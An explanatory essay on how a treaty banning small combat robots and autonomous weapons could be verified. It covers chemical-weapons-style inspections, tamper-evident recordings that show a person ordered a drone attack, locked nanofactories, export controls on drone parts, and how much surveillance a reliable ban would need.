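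If a country had 10,000 possible sites and 100 of them held weapons, inspectors who visited 32 at random would have little more than one chance in four of finding any. In Syria, by contrast, inspectors suspected particular sites, and later they had documents and a government that wanted them to succeed. Until then, a lack of cooperation had hindered them more than any lack of technical skill.

Even a helpful government may not know everything its predecessor hid. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* ("New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria") that he doubted a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible. He partly blamed Israeli air strikes and fighting in the region that had forced inspectors to leave in March 2026.

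Inspection failed only partly in Syria. The OPCW did not certify the false declaration, and its doubts turned out to be right. An inspectorate for small robots might likewise warn other states that a declaration was inconsistent years before it could produce a robot as evidence, though whether those states acted on the warning would be a political question.

### Trade secrets and managed access

Companies fear that inspectors will carry their secrets to competitors. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, under which the inspected state and the inspectors agree on what the inspectors may see. In a challenge inspection, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computer displays. It may ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random, and in exceptional cases it may admit only certain inspectors to a room. It must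 still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides complies with the treaty.

Chemical samples make this compromise easier. The state can insist that inspectors test a sample only for banned chemicals and their breakdown products. The test can then show whether a nerve agent is present without revealing how the company makes its paint or medicine.

Managed access would work less well for small robots, because a cover a metre across could hide a million of them. Inspectors would need a similarly narrow test, such as a scanner that showed only whether a box contained objects of a forbidden size and shape. Such a test would be difficult to design because phones, toys and medical devices also contain small motors, cameras and batteries packed together. The scanner would have to show enough detail for inspectors to tell these products from robots, but not so much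 that the companies making them would object.

Altmann saw a partial answer in domestic inspections, since people already accept officials entering private businesses to check workplace safety, pollution and accounts. He thought similar international inspections of civilian industry were conceivable, though fear for commercial secrets would cause problems. He expected much stronger resistance from armed forces.

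### The missing biological protocol

The talks on biological weapons show that negotiations can fail when states cannot agree on this balance. In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began drafting a protocol to give the treaty the inspection system it lacks. The draft contained challenge inspections, managed access and rules for taking samples. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not reliably catch cheats but would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk, and the negotiations stopped.

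Altmann thought the draft could probably also cope with advances based on nanotechnology, and he wanted states to start again. Ibrügger supported that call in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly.

Small robots resemble biological weapons more than chemical ones in several ways. A very small quantity can be dangerous, the equipment for making it has many peaceful uses, and a state could destroy its stock before a visit and replace it afterwards. These were among the main reasons people doubted that inspections for biological weapons would work. But a forbidden robot would be easier to identify than a germ and stronger evidence of a violation than a flask of bacteria, because it can't be mistaken for a natural disease and a scientist can't claim to have found it in a patient.

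### Better sensors for inspectors

Nanotechnology might also help the inspectors. Ibrügger believed that it would provide new verification tools, such as nanoscale sensors, to reinforce the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The idea is physically sound because very fine particles and porous materials have a large surface area for their volume, so they can catch more of the molecules a detector is designed to find. The Foresight Institute's *Security implications of nanotechnology* singled out the claim as a positive point in a worrying subject.

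Altmann more modestly predicted that verification sensors about a centimetre in size could exist within five years of 2005, and that they would need nanotechnology only for tasks that required special sensitivity.

These sensors are best at detecting substances. They could find a robot that carried poison, or perhaps one that leaked traces of explosive, but a robot with neither has no chemical signature that sets it apart from a phone. Article 36 warned that miniature weapons and firearms without metal may escape existing verification methods. Altmann likewise noted that X-ray machines and metal detectors work less well on weapons with little or no metal.

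Inspectors could also search for the robots' electronics. Counter-espionage teams already use detectors that send out a radio signal and pick up the distorted echo from electronic components, even ones that are switched off. Such a detector can find a microphone inside a plaster wall, but in a barracks or factory full of phones, radios and computers, it would respond to those as well.

All these instruments have a short range, so they can help only after inspectors have reached the right building. They would shorten each search and make inspectors less likely to overlook a box of robots, but they would not reduce the number of sites to visit. Reducing that number would require leaving sensors at the sites between visits, which would start to turn inspection into surveillance.

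## How could a state prove that a person ordered an attack?

If a treaty allows remote-controlled weapons but forbids autonomous ones, inspectors may have to tell apart two physically identical weapons. Some armed drones can already find, track and rank targets by themselves, then wait for an operator to authorize the attack. According to *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, removing that wait could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

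Examining a drone's hardware cannot prove that a person ordered an attack. A radio link shows that a person can control the drone, but the drone may also be able to act without one. Inspecting the software would reveal more, but armies would consider that far too intrusive. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) adds that even clearly written code is hard to interpret and that a state could deliberately obscure it. An army could also upload a different program as soon as the inspectors left.

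### How Altmann changed his view

For these reasons, Altmann in 2005 called checking a rule of human control "practically not feasible". He did not see this as a strong objection to the rule, since most laws of war cannot be verified in advance either but still set standards for judging what soldiers have done. In *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems*, Altmann (2010) called a human decision in each use of a weapon the "minimum requirement".

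He still thinks that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone is unable to attack by itself, but in 2013 he and Gubrud added a way to produce evidence that a person controlled an attack. Under the 2005 rule, anyone judging an attack afterwards would have had to rely on witnesses, wreckage and the attacker's own account. The 2013 scheme requires the attacker to record every attack as it happens and seal the recording against later changes. The state then has to show that a person controlled the attack, which is easier than showing that its drone has no autonomous mode.

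### Recording and sealing an attack

States would register all their remotely operated weapons with a treaty organisation. The operator and the responsible commander would have identity codes, perhaps stored on physical keys needed to operate the weapon. During an attack, the control station would record the video and data shown to the operator, the operator's commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. The state would keep this recording.

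A tamper-proof device at the control station would then compute a hash of the recording. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because everyone would know how its hardware and software work. A hash function H turns a recording R of any length into a short code, h = H(R). The widely used SHA-256 always produces a 256-bit code, and changing one bit of the recording produces a very different code. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from its code, and finding another recording with the same code by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts.

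The glass box would store the hash with the time of the order to fire. A second glass box on the weapon would detect the shot, record its time and store a hash of the weapon's own data. The control station would also send its hash to the weapon's box over the radio link. Inspectors would periodically collect the hashes from both boxes.

### One disputed attack

Suppose a drone fires a missile at a lorry, and the other side claims that the drone chose the target itself. The scheme would work as follows.

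| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The operator marks the lorry on the screen while the control station records |
| 14:02:31.0 | The operator presses "fire", and the station's glass box notes the time |
| 14:02:31.4 | The missile leaves, and the drone's glass box notes the time and hashes the drone's data |
| 14:02:35 | The station's box hashes its recording and sends the code to the drone's box |
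| Three weeks later | Inspectors collect the codes from both boxes |
| Eight months later | The treaty organisation requests the original recordings |

The organisation hashes the recordings again and compares the results with the stored codes. If they match, nobody has changed the recordings since the attack. The order must come before the shot, and the drone's box must contain the station's code, which shows that the drone and the station were in contact. Experts then watch the video, and the accusation fails if they find that an identified person selected the lorry and had enough information to judge it a lawful target.

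A missing or altered recording would not prove that the drone attacked without a human order, since an enemy might have bombed the control station. But if states could lose recordings without consequences, guilty ones would lose them on purpose. The treaty would therefore have to treat failure to produce a valid recording as a violation in itself, with narrow exceptions for recordings lost in combat.

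Anyone who stole the organisation's database could tell from the time stamps when each control station had attacked. Gubrud and Altmann thought a thief would get only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. If the state makes a single hash of a recording, it has to hand over the whole recording, because blurring a secret sensor reading would change the hash. To reveal only part of it, the state would have to hash the parts separately.

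Research on nuclear treaties offers more advanced tools. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines hashes with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that data obey a rule without revealing the data. It also describes using Russian and American hash functions together, so that the seal remains secure as long as one of the functions does.

### What Altmann added in 2024

The 2013 paper proposed releasing recordings only when there was enough evidence to suspect an autonomous attack. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) proposes letting the organisation also choose attacks at random, as Altmann and Gubrud had suggested in 2014. The organisation would wait until the recording no longer mattered to the fighting, probably some months and not much more than a year. States could send the hashes over a secure channel between inspections.

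He also listed signs that should prompt a request: a weapon reacting too fast for a human operator, or a swarm splitting into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control.

Many small drones explode on their targets, destroying any glass box on board. Altmann proposed that these drones send their data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. This preserves the data but weakens the check, because the accused state then controls both sets of evidence in one place.

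Altmann expected few technical difficulties and negligible extra cost, since armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks and hashing software is widely used. The tamper-proof box may be harder to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses a similar device for checking treaties on AI training, a recorder in a tamper-proof case with a design open to public audit. It finds that the device still needs research and development. Altmann also called for simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of cheating.

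### Evidence the attacker does not control

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) also proposes checking after an attack, but mainly with evidence that other people can collect. A wrecked drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated autonomously. The lack of a specialised AI chip suggests that a drone probably did not operate autonomously, although having such a chip proves little. Sensors might also show that a drone reacted faster than a person could. Kallenborn acknowledges that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data.

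Investigators in Ukraine have since used this kind of evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone aimed at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. The drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the station, where it chose its exact target, probably propane tanks, according to Kramer's *New York Times* report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Ukrainian officials said the drone's Nvidia minicomputer was unencrypted, so they could examine the code and see what the drone had been trained to attack.

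Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The lack of radio contact alone would not prove autonomy, because some drones receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, but together with the code it is strong evidence. The public evidence is less complete, because reporters photographed the computers in two other drones and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

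In the attack, a person chose the petrol station, but the drone apparently chose the tank. Gubrud and Altmann's rule requires a person to select the target, so a treaty would have to specify whether naming a building is enough.

### Staged recordings and careless approval

A hash cannot show whether a recording was already false when the box sealed it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents' records, noting that a tamper-evident log can show that nobody changed it later but does not guarantee that it is true. For example, an army could let a drone choose its target, have software generate the order, and film a soldier pretending to give it.

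The time stamps make faking the scene harder, because the army would have to stage it during the attack instead of inventing it months later. But the army could still do this by having a soldier press a button whenever a light comes on. Gubrud and Altmann accepted that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave an order, and aimed for evidence that would be hard to forge. Putting the camera inside the sealed glass box would help, but armies might object to having it in their control rooms.

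An operator may also give a real order without judging the target. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that military oversight often meets the requirement for a human decision in name only, partly because people trust the machine too readily. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, describes a strike on a school that the Pentagon's Maven targeting system had apparently listed as a military compound from outdated data. The people involved deferred to the system. A recording of such an attack could show a genuine human order without showing the mistake.

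Gubrud and Altmann propose a strict standard under which a commander must hold fire unless they have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. The operator might have to take one clear action to select the target and another to attack it. Recordings would help enforce this standard, because inspectors could see what information the operator had and how long the decision took. Inspectors would learn more if control stations also recorded rejected targets, because the number of rejections would help show whether an operator who approved 200 attacks was careful or careless.

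### Unknown attackers and undeclared weapons

The treaty organisation can request a recording only if it knows whom to ask. If an explosion leaves no useful fragments, the organisation could search its database for an order given at the right time. But if member states made 5,000 recorded attacks a day, an explosion timed to the nearest minute would match three or four of them on average. Adding locations would narrow the search but make the database much more valuable to spies.

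An attack may also stay secret for longer than Altmann's waiting period. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 became public only in June 2026. The owner of the company that made the drones said they had a "Terminator Mode" in which they attacked everything they found in an area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video. Such an attack creates no record of a human order. Under the scheme, the missing record would count against the state, but only if somebody learned of the attack.

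States could also keep unregistered weapons that have no glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann replied that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing, which is hard to hide on a large scale. Gubrud expected national intelligence services to notice any programme big enough to threaten other countries. This argument is more convincing for large weapons than for small robots, which an army could test inside a warehouse. A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the drone in Zaporizhzhia had been trained in virtual reality, so some of the work may not need a test range.

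Altmann's recording duty applies to attacks in armed conflict. It would not cover a secret service that uses a small robot to murder someone in peacetime, and the service would have strong reasons not to keep a record.

### When the enemy jams the link

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to want autonomy, because a drone that needs an order is useless if the order cannot reach it. Under Gubrud and Altmann's rule, an operator without reliable control must not use the weapon, even if jamming then makes the drone useless. Many drones already reduce the effect of jamming by locking on to a target that a person has chosen and completing the last part of the flight alone. The recording would show the person's choice, but not whether the drone switched to another target after losing contact.

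Jamming could also make a lawful attack look suspicious. In the example above, the station's code reaches the drone four seconds after the order. If jamming begins during those seconds, the drone's box never receives the code that would prove contact. Sending a preliminary code with the order would solve this.

The clocks also need regular correction. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by about a second a day, more than the 0.4 seconds between order and shot in the example, so the shot could appear to come before the order. Drones can correct their clocks by satellite, but an enemy may jam that signal as well.

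### Robots of a few centimetres

Altmann and Suter recommend the same scheme for small armed drones. Even a very small drone could easily store the codes. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes and a time stamp about 8, so the 2 megabytes of permanent memory on the 2.2-gram controller board in their survey could hold about 50,000 pairs.

Video takes much more space. The smallest camera listed produces 102,400 pixels per frame. At one byte per pixel, without compression, the same memory would fill after about 20 frames, less than a second of ordinary video. A memory card weighing less than a gram would provide enough space, but the video would be recoverable only if the robot survived. A robot that explodes has to transmit its video beforehand, which uses much more power than the camera's 12 milliwatts.

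Antenna size is another limit. Altmann and Suter think drones as small as 10 centimetres could communicate well enough at the wavelengths now in use. Smaller ones might need shorter wavelengths, which generally pass less well through walls.

Human control already requires the radio, so the scheme's main extra burden is the glass box. On a drone the weight of the 33-gram Black Hornet, a 5-gram box would take up most of the roughly 6 grams available for a weapon. Designers would probably leave the box out and compute both hashes at the control station, which would remove the separate check on the weapon. Altmann's 2005 size limit avoids this problem because it applies regardless of who or what gives the order.

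## Could control of production replace control of weapons?

Limits on the number of weapons would mean little if a state with a nanofactory could wait until a crisis to build them. Altmann wrote in his 2006 book that making nearly unlimited arms at little cost "would contradict the very idea of quantitative arms control". Treder quoted the line in a review of the book, and *The nanobot will always get through*, a post on the history blog Airminded, repeats it.

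The alternative is to control the machine that makes the weapons. If no nanofactory would build a small combat robot, inspectors would not have to search a country for a box of them. The most detailed plan of this kind came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, the think tank that Treder founded with Chris Phoenix.

### A factory that needs permission

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, treat the factory and its products as separate problems. A car made by molecular manufacturing cannot copy itself, so officials could judge it like any other car. The factory is more dangerous because it could make weapons or more factories. They wanted to build limits into each factory and then let almost everyone have one.

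Their personal nanofactory would be about the size of a microwave oven. The devices that join molecules would be fixed inside it and would depend on its power supply, so they could not work alone. To make something, the owner would go through four steps:

1. The owner picks a design from a central library, and the factory sends a request to a central controller.
2. The controller checks the conditions attached to the design. A medical tool might need a doctor's request, a commercial product might need a payment, and a country might forbid some products on its territory.
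3. The controller sends the design with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that any factory can check.
4. The factory checks the signature and builds the product only if it is valid.

The factory could also need a constant connection to the controller, and it would disable itself permanently if somebody cut the connection. If somebody tried to open the factory, it would send an alarm, and the police would arrest the person. The controller could shut down every factory of a given model if engineers found a security flaw. Phoenix and Treder also considered a factory with a fixed list of designs and no connection, but it would be less useful, and an owner might take it apart and reprogram it.

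Owners could copy the factory as often as they liked, since every copy would have the same lock. They could also invent new products by combining ready-made blocks of about a billion atoms each. Some blocks would contain a motor or a computer, but none would contain machinery for joining molecules, so nobody could combine them into a new nanofactory. Software would check each design for stored energy, mechanical strength and computing power, and people would review the few that looked risky.

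### Would the lock stop a small robot?

The rule about blocks prevents unauthorised factories, but not small robots. A block of a billion carbon atoms packed as in diamond would be about 180 nanometres wide, so a robot the size of a one-millimetre cube could contain more than a hundred billion blocks. Phoenix and Treder expected children to play safely with advanced robotics. Stopping small combat robots would therefore depend on which products the administrators approved. The energy check might catch a robot with an explosive charge inside, but not an unarmed flying robot whose owner later added a gram of explosive or a drop of poison.

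Factories could enforce Altmann's size limit without inspectors if their design software rejected every self-propelled machine smaller than 20 centimetres. Owners could try to evade the limit by making harmless-looking parts separately and joining them by hand. That would be easy for a hand-sized drone but very hard for an insect-sized one, so the software check would work best against the smallest robots, which are also the hardest for inspectors to find.

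### An administration and a treaty

In October 2003 the Center called for an international administration to run such a system. Treder, in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT*, said creating it might take as long as twenty years and the technology could arrive sooner. The Center believed no existing body could manage all the risks and benefits. It expected the new one to be extremely difficult to design and even harder to put in place, according to KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003). Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) summarises one reason for the urgency, Phoenix's forecast that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades and perhaps within ten years. Twenty-three years later, neither the factory nor the administration exists.

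Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, had already argued that no single organisation could administer the technology alone. Police forces and armies can stop dangerous products, but they rely on force and secrecy and resist change. Companies develop goods that people will pay for but neglect those who cannot pay. Open-source programmers and scientists give their work away but dislike authority. Phoenix wanted all three groups to share a network of nanofactories, much as governments, companies and volunteers had built the Internet together.

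Treder also hoped that consultations with relevant organisations would eventually lead to an International Nanotechnology Arms Control Treaty (INTACT), since existing treaties might not apply to these weapons, but this was a goal and had not been drafted. Movanet (2007) replied in a blog post, *A Nanotechnology Arms Control Treaty?*, that INTACT would also have to be a "policing treaty", because companies and individuals could make such weapons as well as states. This explains the appeal of a built-in lock, which restricts anyone who owns a factory for as long as it holds, whereas a treaty creates duties for governments.

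### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Guidelines address a different danger, machines that copy themselves out of control. They grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and their model was the set of rules that biologists had adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, who both helped to draft the guidelines, set out the contents. The central rule is that no artificial replicator may be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could follow it in several ways:

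- **Artificial "vitamins":** the machine needs a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature.
- **Broadcast control:** the machine needs instructions sent from outside, and stops copying itself when they stop.
- **Encrypted blueprints:** any copying error turns the whole blueprint into nonsense, so the machine cannot evolve.
- **Termination dates and audit trails:** the machine stops working after a set time, and the system records what it has copied.

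Such safeguards work well against accidents because they can back each other up. Suppose a replicator with three safeguards escapes from a laboratory, and each safeguard fails once in a thousand escapes. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a billion escapes.

That calculation does not apply to a weapons laboratory, which can supply the vitamin, broadcast its own instructions and leave out the termination date. It can also obey every rule about replication, because a small combat robot does not need to copy itself. A factory that fully complied with these design rules could make a million armed robots. Treder made a similar point in Foresight Institute's *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, writing that nanofactories "can't run amok, but the people using them might."

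In the sixth version of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) says the main risk of molecular manufacturing lies in what people make with it, and concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. Some of the guidelines do address misuse. They would restrict a product if it threatened global security and, as far as possible, keep the means of developing molecular manufacturing in the hands of "responsible actors" who had agreed to follow the guidelines. But Jacobstein acknowledges that people would find it hard to agree on who counts as responsible.

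The guidelines are also voluntary. By 2006 they were scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments would rate themselves from 0 to 5. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of possible safety standards, covering self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. Self-regulation worked for genetic engineering, where privately funded researchers submitted their plans for review even though they did not have to. But those researchers wanted to avoid accidents, while a weapons laboratory intends its products to do harm.

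### Watching for mass production

Gubrud made a narrower claim than the Center. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he accepted that people could easily dismiss a complete ban on making weapons with assemblers as unverifiable. He thought the greatest threat to other countries was the sheer mass of weapons a state might produce. A promise not to produce weapons on that scale, or prepare the facilities to do so, "is not an unverifiable commitment", he wrote. States could let treaty partners keep agreed monitoring equipment on their territory.

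He did not specify what the equipment would measure, but energy is a good candidate because every kilogram of product takes energy to make. Drexler estimated that early molecular manufacturing would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram, and that most of this energy would end up as heat. The table applies that figure to one-gram robots.

| Output | Energy needed | Average power if made in a day | Average power if made in a year |
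|---|---|---|---|
| A million robots (1 tonne) | 28 megawatt-hours | 1.2 megawatts | 3.2 kilowatts |
| A billion robots (1,000 tonnes) | 28 gigawatt-hours | 1.2 gigawatts | 3.2 megawatts |
| A trillion robots (a million tonnes) | 28 terawatt-hours | 1.2 terawatts | 3.2 gigawatts |

Making a million tonnes in a day, as in the bottom row, would take about a third of the world's average electricity output, so a state could not hide it from anyone monitoring its power stations. A workshop that made a million robots over a year, as in the top row, would use about as much power as two household electric heaters. Gubrud's method could therefore detect preparations for a war between great powers, but not a supply of robots for assassinations, or even one large enough for a surprise attack on a few key sites.

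The Center's plan would make Gubrud's method harder to use. His monitors would look for unusual production facilities, but if every household had a nanofactory, production facilities would already be everywhere. A government that found a way to remove the locks on 50 million home factories, each drawing one kilowatt, could make 1,800 tonnes of weapons an hour. Monitors might see electricity use rise, but only after production had begun. A country relying on Gubrud's monitoring would do better to keep its nanofactories few, large and in known places.

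Gubrud also expected a weak monitoring system to break down when states most needed it, because in a serious crisis even a threat of violence could make a government withdraw. Expelling the monitors would be a warning, but a late one if the factories copied themselves quickly. He therefore wanted states to set up the system in peacetime.

### What a satellite could see

Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, recommended that satellites in geostationary orbit continuously scan the Earth's surface in infrared for fast-growing hot spots. His paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), addressed the danger of runaway replicators that consume living matter, often called "grey goo".

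The method works because replicators that copy themselves faster also give off more heat. The heat they release each second is roughly

P = E × M / t

where E is the energy released in building a kilogram, M is the total mass of the replicators and t is the time each takes to copy itself. Fast replicators would reveal themselves early, and slow ones would leave time for a defence. Freitas calculated that replicators which consumed the whole biosphere slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need around 20 months.

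His example of replicators on the sea floor shows how much the method could miss. He estimated that instruments of the time could detect about 2 trillion watts of extra heat spread across the world's seabed. Replicators that copied themselves every 1,000 seconds would produce that much heat once they weighed 20,000 tonnes. If they copied themselves once a day, they would not produce it until they weighed about 1.7 million tonnes. Either amount is tiny compared with the carbon in the oceans, so they would still be detected early enough to save the biosphere. But even 20,000 tonnes of replicators has the same mass as 20 billion one-gram robots.

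Heat is even less useful for finding finished weapons. Robots that do not copy themselves give off no heat of this kind once they leave the factory, and a box of them is at room temperature. While they are being made, a few kilowatts would not stand out from the power used by a building's heating, lights and computers.

More efficient manufacturing would weaken both Freitas's method and any monitoring of electricity use. Drexler thought manufacturing might in theory release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would make every figure in the table a thousand times smaller. Freitas doubted that early systems would be much more efficient than living things, which need about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take up. He accepted that slow replicators could escape heat detection and wanted to add direct sampling of land, sea and air.

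Some people doubted that anyone could build a worldwide defence in time. Bradbury replied in a mailing-list debate that existing sensors could already detect very small hot spots (*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, 2000). He may well have been right about the sensors, but even a better sensor cannot distinguish a small workshop's heat from an ordinary building's.

### One unlocked factory

A treaty on an army's robots can still be useful if inspectors miss one box of them. The Center's system has much less room for error, because an unrestricted factory can make more unrestricted factories. Phoenix and Treder recognised this danger but thought engineers could make the controls "virtually unbreakable".

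The system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If N people own factories and each has an independent chance p of defeating the lock, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With a billion owners and a one-in-a-billion chance for each, P is 63 percent. To keep P below 1 percent, each owner's chance would have to be below one in a hundred billion. Real attempts would not be independent, since most owners would never try and a few governments would try very hard. But one success would be enough. If an unlocked factory could copy itself in an hour, as Phoenix thought possible, its owner could have a million in 20 hours. The controller could not shut the copies down remotely, because the owner would leave out the remote switch.

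A government might instead build its own factory in secret. Phoenix and Treder thought that once the first nanofactory existed, a second, independent project would be "far easier and far more dangerous". They hoped to reduce demand for such projects by letting people get nearly everything they wanted from the approved factories. Reynolds (2003), a law professor, compared prohibition, military control and modest regulation in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, which likewise includes the warning that "overregulation produces underregulation".

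Generous access to approved factories might well satisfy people who want cheap goods, and it would take customers away from a black market. It would not satisfy a government that wanted weapons, because the approved factories would not make them. A shortage of materials would not stop such a government either. Jacobstein points out that states can partly control nuclear weapons by limiting access to uranium and plutonium, whereas a nanofactory could use carbon, which is available everywhere. He adds that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective could leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it.

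Leaked weapon designs are less dangerous while the factory locks work. A file for an armed robot would have no valid signature, so an approved factory would not build it. But the file would still circulate, and anyone with an unlocked factory could use it at once. Phoenix expected a large trade in "pirate" designs if the authorities were too restrictive. Keeping weapon designs secret would delay their use after the locks failed, but probably not for long.

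### Who holds the key?

The cryptographic signature would give enormous power to whoever controlled the secret key. An administrator could approve weapons for one country and refuse them to its rival, or shut down the factories of political opponents. A thief with the key could do the same. A country that depended on nanofactories for its food, medicine and spare parts could lose its supply within hours. This could even happen by accident if factories disabled themselves whenever the network failed.

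Phoenix thought a nanotechnology police force might need broad powers to use force on "random people or property". He wrote that it was crucial for the police to be incorruptible, but no police force has ever met that standard. *Small Machines, Big Choices*, by the Center's founders, Treder and Phoenix, lists oppressive worldwide government among the risks of molecular manufacturing, alongside the arms race that international regulation is meant to prevent.

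Dividing the power to approve products would make abuse harder. Cryptographers can split a key among several holders so that none can use it alone, and states could require, for example, seven of ten countries to approve each new kind of product. But four countries could then block a useful medicine, and the main powers could still agree to allow themselves weapons that they denied to everyone else. Phoenix and Treder themselves expected the system to protect the interests of existing military institutions.

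### What happens to drone parts

Nobody can test a nanofactory's lock yet, but governments already try to prevent weapons production by restricting the sale of parts and technology. Their main agreement on missiles and drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987. Its strictest rules apply to systems that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and looser rules apply to other systems with that range. The regime covers the Shahed-136, which has a reported range of up to 2,000 kilometres. Nearly all small drones, such as the Black Hornet, fall far below the range and payload thresholds.

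Lowering these limits would not be enough, because drone makers can buy ordinary electronic parts. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) reports that Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined 20 Shahed-type drones and identified the makers of more than 1,400 components. All but 15 of these components came from companies based outside Russia and Iran. One part made in January 2023 was in a drone recovered in Ukraine that April, about three months later.

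Most of these parts probably left the manufacturer legally. Distributors then resold them, often through China or Hong Kong, to buyers who passed them on. One European manufacturer said it mass-produced its parts without serial numbers and could not trace later sales. Western governments have listed 50 customs categories to watch, which cover more than 90 percent of the components in the weapons that the investigators checked against the list. The governments therefore know fairly well which parts matter, but buyers can still get many of them from countries that do not apply the controls.

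The Center's system would avoid part of this problem, since the controller would authorise each product separately and could require a tracking device in it. Tracing has had some success even with ordinary parts. The investigators sent more than 1,500 requests to manufacturers, and many of the trails led to the same few large distributors. Governments could block several supply routes at once by acting at those distributors.

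Controls can also push a determined state to make its own supplies. In a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024, 29 percent of the components made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those made in 2023. This is a single missile, and Russia's mass-produced drones still relied on foreign parts. But it suggests how a capable state might respond if an international administration refused to let its factories make weapons.

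North Korea's apparent dependence on foreign chips offers more hope for controlling production. One of its missiles contained more than 290 identifiable components, all foreign, and investigators have found no evidence that the country makes its own chips for weapons. Advanced chip factories are scarce, extremely expensive and dependent on specialised suppliers, so they are much easier to control than the chips they sell. The first nanofactory would probably be just as hard to build. Nanofactories would stop being scarce once the owners of the first one used it to make copies, so states would have to agree on controls before that happened.

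## How much surveillance would a reliable ban need?

The amount of surveillance needed depends on whom the ban has to stop. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding an army's stock of small robots, but almost no chance of finding a single robot owned by a murderer.

### Four levels of watching

Proposals for enforcing a ban differ mainly in how many people and places they would monitor. The narrowest would send inspectors only to military sites that a government has declared. At the other extreme, philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a system that would monitor everyone on Earth.

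| What the system watches | Example | Whom it could stop | Who could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared military sites | Visits to bases and training grounds | An army that openly stocks the robots and trains with them | A government that moves the work to civilian companies |
| Civilian industry and laboratories as well | Altmann's full inspection scheme | A large secret programme | A secret service that wants a few dozen robots |
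| Every machine able to make the weapon | Locked nanofactories | Companies, armed groups and individuals who depend on those machines | Anyone able to build an unrestricted machine |
| Every person | Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" | A lone killer | The government that runs the system |

A wider surveillance system does not always give the protection that a narrower one does. A government that films all its citizens also films its own weapons engineers, but it will not report itself for breaking the ban. Other countries would still need to send inspectors.

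Monitoring the equipment used to make small combat robots works best against weapons that nobody has yet built, because they require rarer tools. A hobbyist can build a hand-sized drone with a soldering iron, a laptop and perhaps a 3-D printer, and no authority could usefully register all of those. An insect-sized robot needs much finer tools, which far fewer workshops own, and the first nanofactories would be rarer still.

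### Altmann's case against relying on national armies

Altmann expected nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI to produce many kinds of dangerous devices, not only small robots, that would be very small and widespread. He ended his 2005 report by arguing that international inspectors would need powers like those that workplace inspectors and police have within their own countries to check a ban on such devices.

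Armed forces would resist such inspections, because they prepare for war by exploiting new technology and keeping it secret. A government that let the inspectors in might leave its army unable to do its main job. If it kept them out, its rivals could not trust it and would have reason to arm themselves. Altmann concluded that national armed forces might no longer be able to reliably keep a country safe.

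Altmann's remedy was to move towards an international monopoly of legitimate force. Within a country, only the state may lawfully use force, apart from exceptions such as self-defence. He wanted international institutions to gain a similar role, with criminal courts to try individuals and a force strong enough to prevent or punish illegal violence. Countries would depend less on their own armies as this force grew.

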